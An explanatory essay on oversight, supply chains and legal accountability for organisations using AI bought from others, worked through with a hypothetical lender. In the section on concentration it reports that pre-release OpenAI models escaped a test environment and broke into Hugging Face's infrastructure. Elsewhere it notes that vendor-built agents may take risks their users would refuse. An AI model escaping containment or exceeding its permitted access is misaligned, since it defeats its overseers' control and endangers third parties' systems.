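# Human oversight and accountability when organisations use opaque AI supplied by others

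## Why AI bought from others is hard to oversee

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A bank, hospital or local council buys a product from a software company. That company has often built the product on a model that someone else trained, and the model may run on yet another firm's computers.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The supplier is the company that sells or licenses the system to the deployer. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and may also be the supplier. The AI supply chain is made up of all the companies whose models, data, software or computing the system depends on. These terms vary between sources. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. *Regulating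 autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, and "user" for the organisation at the end of the chain.

Buying an AI system is convenient, but the organisation that deploys it has to answer for its mistakes. If a lender's system wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant complains to the lender and has probably never heard of the company that trained the model. The lender must then explain a decision it may be unable to reconstruct, made by software that may have changed since anyone last tested it.

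### How organisations come to use AI they did not build

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses in early 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. Of the firms that used AI for language and text, 71% had bought it ready-made, while 14% had developed it in-house or adapted existing software. In-house work was most common for machine learning, at only 24%. The Office for National Statistics estimates that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. They most often got it through outside software, either free or purchased.

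Organisations sometimes acquire AI without deciding to buy it, because a supplier adds it to software they already have, such as an assistant in an office suite or a meeting tool. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Ways to buy AI*, a guide for public buyers, describes AI that suppliers add to services already under contract. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's memo to company boards, notes that such additions may not prompt a new risk review or a renegotiation. Small purchases, subscriptions and donations can also go unreviewed, according to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that institutions buy to flag struggling students.

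When a deployer deliberately buys AI, it usually buys a specialised product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants or reads scans. It knows that the product uses AI but may not know who developed that AI.

The remaining route is to use a foundation model directly, meaning a large general model on which many different products are built. The deployer connects its own software to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A purchasing guide from the City of San José describes this route as more flexible than a ready-made assistant but more labour-intensive. Going direct removes one company from the chain, but the deployer has to do the adapting and testing that company would have done, and the model's inner workings remain just as hidden.

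A hypothetical lender that took the middle route uses a supplier's product to screen 10,000 loan applications a month. The supplier built the product on another company's foundation model and runs it on cloud servers rented from a third company. The lender pays the supplier £240,000 a year, or £2 per application, and has no contract with either of the other two companies.

### Three sources of opacity

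Opacity, often called the "black box" problem, means that those responsible for a system cannot find out how or why it produces its results. Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, a paper on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical expertise in the reader, and a complexity in machine learning that persists even when an expert has full access. The distinction matters to buyers because a contract can do a lot to reduce secrecy, a little to make up for missing expertise, and almost nothing to reduce complexity.

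Vendors choose to withhold algorithms, training data and decision logic from buyers by invoking trade secrets, as *Fairness Theatre* describes, and many buyers lack the bargaining power to object. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests to forty-two US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about the systems they were using, such as the training data or the inputs that went into a decision. A buyer can make disclosure a condition of the sale, under a confidentiality agreement if need be, but a supplier can only hand over what it has. If the developer never told a lender's supplier what data it trained the model on, the lender can't get that information through its contract with the supplier.

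A lack of expertise is a different problem, since the same file may be clear to a statistician and useless to a loan officer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about military use, builds on Burrell in arguing that a system can be understandable in principle and still be opaque in practice to the person who has to rely on it. Bought AI is especially prone to this because the lack of skill that leads a firm to use a supplier also makes it hard for the firm to check what the supplier delivers. Many of the firms that DSIT interviewed bought ready-made tools because they lacked technical knowledge. "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own," one small retailer told the interviewers. Firms already using AI were often unclear about what technology lay underneath it. A contract can include training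 or some hours with the supplier's engineers, but the buyer is then learning about the product from the people selling it, so the lender would still want someone of its own who can understand the answers.

Even after full disclosure, these models remain complex because of how they are made. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit the data, with no programmer writing the rules. Even a developer who has all of those numbers cannot tell from them, in terms a person can follow, why one applicant scored lower than another. A language model will readily produce an explanation of itself, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation has no necessary connection with the truth. The lender can still secure a contractual right to test how the system behaves from the outside, or it could choose a simpler model. A scorecard that adds up points for income and past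 defaults has little of this complexity, so if its supplier keeps it secret, disclosure would remove nearly all of the opacity.

Sometimes nobody in the supply chain has the missing fact, a kind of ignorance that does not fit neatly under any of Burrell's headings. Reed and colleagues observe that a company may create a risk without noticing, or that the risk may come from the way two companies' components interact and so appear only in use. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a paper on hiring tools, finds that vendors control how the tools work but see little of how they perform for different employers. Suppose that the invented lender has just started lending to self-employed people. The supplier knows that its training data contained few of them, and the lender knows that they now make up a fifth of its applicants. Neither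 fact looks worrying alone, so someone has to put the two together to see the problem.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

When a bought AI system fails, moral responsibility falls on people who contributed to the failure. *Don't blame me* (2026) sets out the usual requirements: a person's actions must have led to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. In its experiment on people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

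Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a result and bear the consequences. It can fall on someone who understood very little. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate or accept a penalty.

A loan officer at the hypothetical lender carries little moral responsibility for approving a bad refusal if they had only a minute to review it and no idea what produced the score. The lender is still accountable. It may recover some money from its supplier if the contract allows, but the applicant and the regulator will come to the lender for an explanation. Cleary Gottlieb describe this as a misalignment, because the deployer remains legally accountable while the vendor often has technical control and makes the design decisions. This arrangement is problematic if, as some legal scholars argue, accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and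 control.

### Four conditions of meaningful human oversight

Lawmakers usually respond by putting a person in charge of the system. But human oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. At the lender, a reviewer needs to see the application and the factors behind the score, and to have some idea of how often the score is wrong. The reviewer also needs enough skill to tell a thin credit history from a bad one, and the authority to approve an application against the recommendation without suffering for it. Time is limited because 10,000 applications a month is roughly 480 every working day, so a single reviewer who opened every file would have about one minute for each.

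The official texts set similar requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose staff with competence, training and authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that a person's mere presence does not satisfy Article 14. EU legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring. In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. It treats the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision. Under the guidance, human involvement is meaningful only if a trained person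 with discretion to alter the decision reviews it before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain automated.

That last point is stricter than some accounts of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene, without taking part in every decision. The lender could meet that definition with a small team watching for odd patterns in the scores, but UK law could still class each refusal as solely automated. Under both accounts, a person who rubber-stamps outputs is not overseeing anything.

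Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the requirements differently. They argue that an overseer needs causal power, which is close to authority; epistemic access, which covers information and the skill to use it; self-control; and fitting intentions. They do not list time separately, but it affects most of these. Intentions are a useful addition. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but their managers set volume targets and many notices went out without proper review.

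All four conditions can fail in one office. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes such a case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Client advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too many cases and too little training, the display made it hard to judge whether a classification was right, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

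This is a reason to be cautious about firms' own reports of checking. In DSIT's survey, 67% of businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking, and only 2% reported none. But the question was about the amount of checking, and an adviser in the Polish system could have truthfully reported plenty. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also cause a reviewer to fail even when they have everything else they need.

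Opacity mostly limits the information reviewers have, and it raises the skill they need to interpret it. Outside supply also limits information, and it reduces the organisation's authority to fix problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone studies results over weeks and then recalibrates or retrains the system. An organisation that builds its own AI can do both. The invented lender can quickly reverse a single refusal, but if the score is unfair to self-employed applicants in general, only the supplier or developer can fix it. The lender can complain, work around the fault or stop using the product. The paper also warns of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and an outside supply chain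 makes that more likely. Autonomy mainly reduces reviewers' time and authority, because a system that acts without waiting for approval may have finished before the reviewer looks.

### What an AI agent adds

So far the lender's product only makes recommendations. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through other software. Reed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy, in which the human keeps control of the goal and the agent controls the solution. The agent can revise its plan as new information comes in, call on other AI systems for help, and carry out transactions directly.

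If the supplier upgrades the lender's product in this way, the lender sets a goal, such as deciding every application within a day while keeping defaults below a certain rate. The agent then chooses whether to request bank statements, which outside databases to consult and when to send the refusal letter. A reviewer who could once compare a score with a file now has to follow a sequence of steps that may differ between applicants, and a mistake in an early step may affect every later one. By the time the refusal letter reaches the applicant, the reviewer can only reverse a decision that has already been made.

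Organisations have always answered for employees who choose their own methods, but Reed and colleagues argue that such employees are a poor comparison for AI agents. An agent can confuse correlation with cause in ways a human colleague would not, and an agent built by an outside firm may accept risks that its user would refuse, without the user being able to tell. The comparison also assumes that the employer can watch the employee work, but Cleary Gottlieb notes that customers have limited ability to monitor or constrain what an agent inside a vendor's product does on the vendor's own systems.

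In early 2025 only 7% of the AI-using businesses in DSIT's survey had agents. About two thirds of those had bought them ready-made, although that figure is based on 59 firms. Very few of the businesses DSIT interviewed could say how an agent works.

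## Tracing the suppliers behind a system

An organisation has to know who its suppliers are before it can question them. The contract for the hypothetical lender's loan-screening product names the company that sells it, but it may not mention who trained the model, whose data the supplier used or who owns the servers.

### Drawing up the list

The lender starts by listing every AI system its staff use. Purchase records will show the loan-screening product, but they miss free tools and features that suppliers have switched on inside existing software. To find those, someone has to check the settings of the office suite, the customer database and the phone system, read the suppliers' recent release notes, and ask staff what they use. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if nobody gets into trouble for admitting they use an unapproved chatbot.

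For each entry, the lender notes which decisions the system affects and which manager is in charge of it. The lender can then trace the suppliers behind the most serious systems first, such as a tool that helps refuse loans, and leave a tool that summarises meetings until later.

The lender then traces each system's suppliers, starting with the company that sold it. The lender asks which model the product uses, who trained it, whose data was used to adapt it, and where it runs. It also asks whether an integrator, a firm that fits a product into the buyer's own systems, changed anything. Some of these questions may have more than one answer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and that ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. A product can therefore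 send some requests to one developer and the rest to another, so the lender should ask which models the product uses and when it uses each.

Finally, the lender records what each party knows, what it controls and what it has promised. Suppose that the tracing turns up a company the lender had never heard of, which sold the supplier the past loan records that it used to adapt the model. The lender's table might look like this:

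| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Who applies, whom it refuses, which loans default | Its own lending rules; whether to keep using the product | To applicants and regulators: lawful, explicable decisions |
| Supplier | How it adapted the model and which version it uses | The design of the score and the timing of product updates | To the lender: a working service and confidentiality |
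| Data company | Where the loan records came from | Which records it sells | To the supplier: the right to use the records. To the lender: nothing |
| Developer | How it trained the model | The model, its updates and its retirement date | To the supplier: access on standard terms. To the lender: nothing |
| Cloud host | Outages, server load and location | The servers | To the supplier: a level of availability. To the lender: nothing |

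The lender pays £240,000 a year, but only one of the other four companies has promised it anything. That company can't reliably promise more than its own suppliers have promised it. If the developer can retire a model at three months' notice, a supplier that guarantees the lender twelve months risks breaking that promise.

The table also shows where one party has the knowledge and another has the control. For example, the supplier can adjust the score but never learns which loans default. The lender, which can't adjust the score itself, could easily fix this by sending the supplier its default figures. Other gaps are harder to close, and a first draft of the table would probably have "unknown" in several cells, with a note of whom the lender asked and when. An AI bill of materials, a supplier's itemised list of the components in its product, could fill some of them.

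### How far a company can see

The answers become less informative with each step away from the lender. Cobbe, Veale and Singh called this the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). As Cen and colleagues summarise it, a company has a limited view of the supply chain beyond the partners it has contracts with. The lender can press its supplier for answers, and the supplier can press the developer. But the lender's question reaches the developer second-hand, if at all, and the developer has no obligation to reply to the lender.

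The horizon also limits what the developer can see. The developer may not know that its model is screening loans, so it has no reason to warn anyone that the model handles irregular income badly. Habit also contributes. Widder and Nafus (2023), cited by Cen and colleagues, interviewed engineers and found that people working on modular systems took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain.

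System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a language model ahead of any user's request, illustrate the problem. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a supply chain can add its own instructions, which can significantly alter the model's behaviour, and that each can see only what it added itself. In the lender's case, the developer might instruct the model to be careful with financial judgements, the supplier might tell it to treat gaps in income as a warning sign, and the lender might add its own policy on minimum earnings. If the model then marks down a plumber who had little work in February, the lender can read only its own instructions. It can ask the supplier for the supplier's, but the developer's are out of its reach.

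### When every part complies and the whole discriminates

Each company can check its own part, find nothing wrong and still contribute to an unfair result. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* makes this argument about hiring, where one company's software may read the CVs, another's may rank the candidates, and the employer sets the cut-off. A CV reader that shows no bias on its own can contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off.

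Under the four-fifths rule, a common yardstick in US employment law, an employer has to justify its selection procedure if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The rule doesn't apply to British lending, but the same calculation is useful here. A fifth of the lender's applicants are self-employed. Suppose an application has to pass the supplier's score and then an affordability rule the lender wrote itself.

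| Stage | Employed | Self-employed | Self-employed rate as a share of employed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass the supplier's score | 7,600 (95%) | 1,600 (80%) | 84% |
| Pass the lender's rule, of those left | 4,560 (60%) | 800 (50%) | 83% |
| Pass both | 57% | 40% | 70% |

The supplier tests its score and gets 84%, and the lender tests its rule and gets 83%. Both results are above the threshold, so each company has evidence that it complies. Together, though, the score and the rule let through self-employed applicants at 70% of the rate for employees. In this simplest case the two gaps multiply, but components can also interact, for example if one program records irregular deposits as missing income and the next treats missing income as a sign of risk.

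The hiring paper goes further, claiming that no single party could audit the combined system even if all of them cooperated. That seems too strong for the lender, which sees the applications and the outcomes and could calculate the 70% by itself. But when each part passes its own test, the lender can't readily work out which part to change or whom to ask to change it. An employer may be in a worse position, because recruitment platforms such as LinkedIn can hold the applicant data that an audit needs and have no obligation to share it.

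The paper reviews the literature and examines the EU AI Act and laws in Colorado and New York City. It explains how compliant parts can combine to produce discrimination, but does not establish how often this happens because it did not test a working system.

The paper's most concrete evidence comes from New York, where Local Law 144 has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The law puts no duties on vendors, which can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. According to research that the paper cites, only 5% of employers posted the required reports. An analysis of 116 audits that employers filed found widespread under-reporting, including missing demographic data. The law also leaves unclear what counts as "the tool" when a system combines several companies' components, so an audit can cover only one of them. The 5% figure may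 have other causes, such as employers deciding that the law did not cover them. Still, the law was likely to produce incomplete audits because it assigns the whole duty to employers, who have the least access to the software.

### A public map of the industry

If companies can't identify suppliers beyond those they contract with, an outsider might be able to trace the chain from public documents. Cen and colleagues tried to do this for the whole industry in November 2026. They searched Google for news of partnerships, investments and other deals involving 36 large model developers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then ran each of more than 13,000 documents through a language model twice to extract every relationship it found between two organisations, with its type and direction. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared, they had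 a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were right on every point checked, one listed a finished deal as merely proposed, and the sources for the other four could not be checked. The sample is small, but it suggests that the extraction is fairly reliable where a source still exists.

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the best-connected organisations. Chip and computing companies such as TSMC were furthest upstream, meaning they supply others more than others supply them. US federal agencies, Uber and Salesforce were among those furthest downstream, which is roughly where the lender would be.

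The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the square of each company's share of the recorded links between companies. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same score. The index for AI models was 0.036, so the 1,204 companies in that part of the network were about as concentrated as 28 companies with equal shares. Computing and hardware were more concentrated, with 740 companies equivalent to about 18. Across the whole network, the best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80% of the links.

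These numbers count reported deals and don't directly measure market share. The researchers think that weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration. But they searched for 36 big developers by name, which was bound to put those developers near the centre. They also report that concentration is rising, but the evidence is mixed. The share held by the top tenth has risen since late 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which normally indicates less concentration.

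For the lender, the map is most useful at the far end of the chain, where it could show who hosts and funds the developer and so fill in cells that the supplier left blank. It probably won't help with the supplier itself, because a small software company's agreement with its data provider is unlikely to make the news. Private contracts don't appear in the map, and about 80% of its links, counted month by month, appear in only one document.

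### What financial firms know about their suppliers

UK financial firms have more practice than most at managing suppliers, and their regulators have surveyed them about it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October, collected responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which had the detailed questions about AI agents.

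Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated as high-materiality (those that matter most to the business), the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Only about 7% of all systems got that rating. These figures imply that about 9.5% of bought-in systems were high-materiality, against 5.4% of the rest. In 2024 the two rates were almost equal. So firms appear to be buying in AI for their more important work, where a lack of knowledge does the most harm.

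Among survey respondents, 77% reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed internally, but only 24% said the same of systems from third parties. For third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, which the accountability horizon weakens. Asked about difficulties with governance, 54% of respondents picked applying the principles of model risk management to suppliers' models, and 49% picked overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34%, behind security and resilience at 40%.

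Firms were more likely to have AI policies than to report checking their systems. Of those that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported each of three more practical controls: ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic reviews.

Agents were already common. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed them and another 14% planned to within a year. The survey sorted them by how much they could do without a person:

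| What the agent may do | Firms that had deployed such agents |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because a firm could report several levels. The 2% amounts to about two firms. No more than 9% had or planned agents for sensitive jobs such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. If the lender took the upgrade that lets its product send refusal letters by itself, it would therefore be in a small minority, at least for the coming year. Agents that write to customers automatically were more common, with 16% of firms having them and 34% either having or planning them.

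The regulators presented the survey as evidence only about the firms that took part, and warned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the scope had changed. The knowledge figures are self-assessments. The ten firms with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems, so the 39% and 53% figures largely describe a few big institutions. Almost half of the firms reported ten systems or fewer. Tracing should be manageable for them, though a firm that has never looked for AI inside its existing software may have undercounted.

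### Depending on a few companies

When many firms trace their systems, the same suppliers recur. In the 2026 survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 survey, the top three made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers.

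This concentration weakens the buyer's bargaining position. According to the hiring paper, infrastructure providers depend very little on any one customer, while customers depend heavily on them. If the lender's supplier spends a tenth of its £240,000 fee on access to the model, the developer would lose £24,000 a year if the lender left. That won't persuade the developer to reveal its training data or delay an update. The supplier has more to lose, so the lender has more influence over it, but little influence over, or view of, the companies further up the chain.

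The technology trade body techUK argues that British financial firms don't need to own their technology as long as they have capability, control and choice. That is reasonable up to a point, and few lenders could train their own model. But a lender may have less choice than it seems. It might line up a second supplier as a backup and then discover that both products use the same developer's model or run on the same cloud. Even separate companies may have close financial ties. Cen and colleagues found reports linking Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months of their data, with investment featuring every time, and reports linking Anthropic and Google in 44. The lender would need to trace the suppliers behind the backup product as carefully as those behind the first before relying on it.

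Concentration also means that firms can fail together. An error in one widely used model could lead many lenders to reject the same applicants at once, so someone refused by one lender could not count on an independent decision from another. Security failures can also spread. In July 2026, pre-release OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts other organisations' models. In Cen and colleagues' network, 942 organisations lie within two supply links downstream of Hugging Face. All of them would have had good reason to check whether the breach affected something they used, but those that had not traced their suppliers would not have known to do so.

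In the Bank of England's survey, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the Treasury has so far designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which puts them under the direct oversight of the financial regulators. All four are listed for the resilience of their services, and the list does not include specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the regime, firms that buy from the designated companies remain responsible for their own checks, risk management and contingency plans.

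## Settling who answers for the results

Once the lender knows which companies are behind its loan-screening product, it needs to know who is responsible when a score is wrong. In most cases, the law holds the lender responsible. Some legal scholars think that is unfair, at least for AI that acts on its own.

### The argument that deployers answer for too much

In July 2026, Reed and colleagues argued that regulators hold organisations responsible for AI risks that those organisations can neither understand nor control. The argument has four premises:

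1. It makes sense to hold a party accountable only if that party has knowledge of a risk and control over it at the same time. The paper takes this from two other legal scholars, Fraser and Suzor.
2. AI supply chains split knowledge from control, as the lender found when it traced its suppliers. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less skilled than the developer, yet it shapes the product for the setting where harm occurs.
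3. Autonomy weakens both. People can't easily foresee what a system will do if it chooses its own steps, and they have fewer chances to stop it.
4. Regulation nevertheless puts almost all of the responsibility on the deployer.

The paper gives three reasons why a deployer may never hear of a risk: commercial secrecy, risks that a company creates without noticing, and risks that arise only when different companies' components interact.

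In the lender's case, the developer might have found that its model misreads irregular deposits and kept the results private. The supplier might have changed how the product treats a month without income and never measured the effect. Or that change might be harmless until the lender adds its own rule on minimum earnings. A good contract could get the lender the developer's test results, if the supplier has them, but not a warning about the other two problems, because nobody knows about them yet. Someone would have to find them by testing the whole system on the lender's own applicants.

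Reed and colleagues also describe an incentive for firms not to monitor their AI closely. A firm that does so collects evidence against itself, and what it finds for one regulator may prove a breach of another regulator's rules, while a firm that barely looks can plead ignorance. They offer this as a criticism of current regulation, but it also counts against their own first premise, because firms that answered only for risks they knew about would have even more reason not to look.

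Microsoft funded the research. It sells AI models and cloud services, so it has an interest in where responsibility falls, although the paper's main proposal is to extend regulation to suppliers.

### Why the deployer should still answer first

The lender chose the product, makes money from it and could stop using it. None of this is true of the applicant, who can't influence the supply chain. That seems a good reason for the lender to explain a refusal and put it right.

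Reed and colleagues consider a version of this reply, in which the AI is the mechanism a firm has chosen for its work, like a machine or a human agent. They answer that the law does not hold people responsible for every failure of a machine or an agent, and that responsibility depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. This answer is only partly convincing, because in English law an employer usually has to compensate people whom its staff wrongfully harm in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. The premise about knowledge and control is persuasive for blame and heavy fines, but much less so for the duty to explain or correct a decision, which a lender can carry out without having been at fault.

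Making the lender pay also gives it a reason to prevent mistakes, but this works only if the lender knows what to fix. Suppose 100 of its 4,640 refusals a month are wrong and each costs £50 to put right, which comes to £60,000 a year. Rechecking borderline refusals by hand would cost £45,000 a year and catch half of the errors, saving £30,000, so it isn't worth doing on cost alone. The supplier could prevent four fifths of the errors, saving £48,000 a year, by spending £20,000 once to retrain the score on more self-employed applicants. The lender would willingly pay for the retraining if it knew this. Otherwise it would go on losing £60,000 a year, and the supplier would have no reason to investigate because the errors cost it nothing.

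Some organisations can also decline a system more easily than others. The lender could go back to a simple scorecard. A firm has less choice when its office software gains an AI assistant overnight, as does a buyer when every product on the market runs on the same two or three models.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible and add duties for other companies according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The two sides still disagree about how much suppliers should owe and how severely regulators should punish a deployer for a fault it had no way of finding. I think the punishment should depend heavily on whether the deployer tried to find the fault.

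### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act already gives duties to both suppliers and users of AI. For the loan-screening product, the supplier would be the system's provider and the lender its deployer. The developer would have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Because the lender is British, the Act would apply to it only if someone used the product's output in the EU, for instance to decide on loans to customers in Ireland.

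The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the supplier would have to manage the system's risks, check its training data, document it and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For credit scoring, the supplier makes that assessment itself, without an outside body.

Reed and colleagues count five main duties for deployers under Article 26: follow the instructions, keep competent people overseeing the system, look after the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if a risk emerges. Most of these are duties of care. The lender must have a monitoring system, for example, but doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will come to harm. The duty to suspend is stricter, and applies once the lender has reason to think the system may present a risk. Under Article 86, a refused applicant can also ask the deployer to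 explain the part the system played.

A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under Article 25 this happens in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. The lender might offer the supplier's score to mortgage brokers under its own brand.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, meaning that it makes a change the provider did not plan for in its assessment, and the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the score on the lender's own loan records could qualify.
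- It gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the lender set up a general office chatbot to rate applicants' creditworthiness, it could become the provider of a credit-scoring system.

The last situation is the easiest to fall into because it requires no engineering. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider and share information, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A lender that ignored such a restriction would take on a provider's duties without any right to the help it needed from the original provider to meet them.

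None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment, summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the Annex III date arrives are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that bought an older product could therefore keep using it for years while its supplier owed none of these duties.

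The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The lender's product doesn't qualify because its supplier used a model developed outside its group. National authorities would supervise the score and the AI Office would supervise the underlying model, so the regulators, too, would each see part of the chain.

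### Who controls the personal data

Data protection law already applies, and it gives most duties to the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The ICO determines each company's role by looking at who actually controls and influences each activity, so a contract that calls the supplier a processor is not decisive.

One product can therefore have different controllers for different activities. The lender is the controller when it decides whether to lend. The supplier is probably a processor while it scores applications on the lender's instructions. If it also uses those applications to improve the product for other customers, it is pursuing its own purpose and is likely to be a controller for that activity. The developer would be a controller for the personal data it chose to train its model on.

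The lender remains a controller even if it gives more decisions to an AI agent. Reed and colleagues reason that choosing an agent that decides how to process data is itself a decision about how to process it. They describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument.

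In practice, the duty is less absolute than it sounds. Regulators' enforcement policies are often more lenient towards firms that followed official guidance, and a severe penalty is hard to justify for an isolated failure in a well-run system. Reed and colleagues think the working standard is closer to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less than a guarantee.

The EU's Court of Justice has extended some duties to companies that supply scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a low score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it outlined its methods but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that if only the lender's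 refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which generally wouldn't have one.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot dictate that trade secrecy always prevails.

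The second ruling is probably more useful to a lender. An applicant can act on an explanation such as "You would have passed with six more months of regular income", and a supplier can often work that out without revealing its formula. UK courts may take both rulings into account but do not have to follow them. The first ruling also fits less well where a supplier scores applications purely on a lender's instructions, because SCHUFA ran its own scoring business on its own records.

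### Who pays for the harm

In the best-known case of a company disowning its AI, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 including interest and fees.

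*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a small claim and does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal did not consider whether a supplier should share liability. But the case shows that a firm can expect little sympathy if it blames its software after a customer has relied on it.

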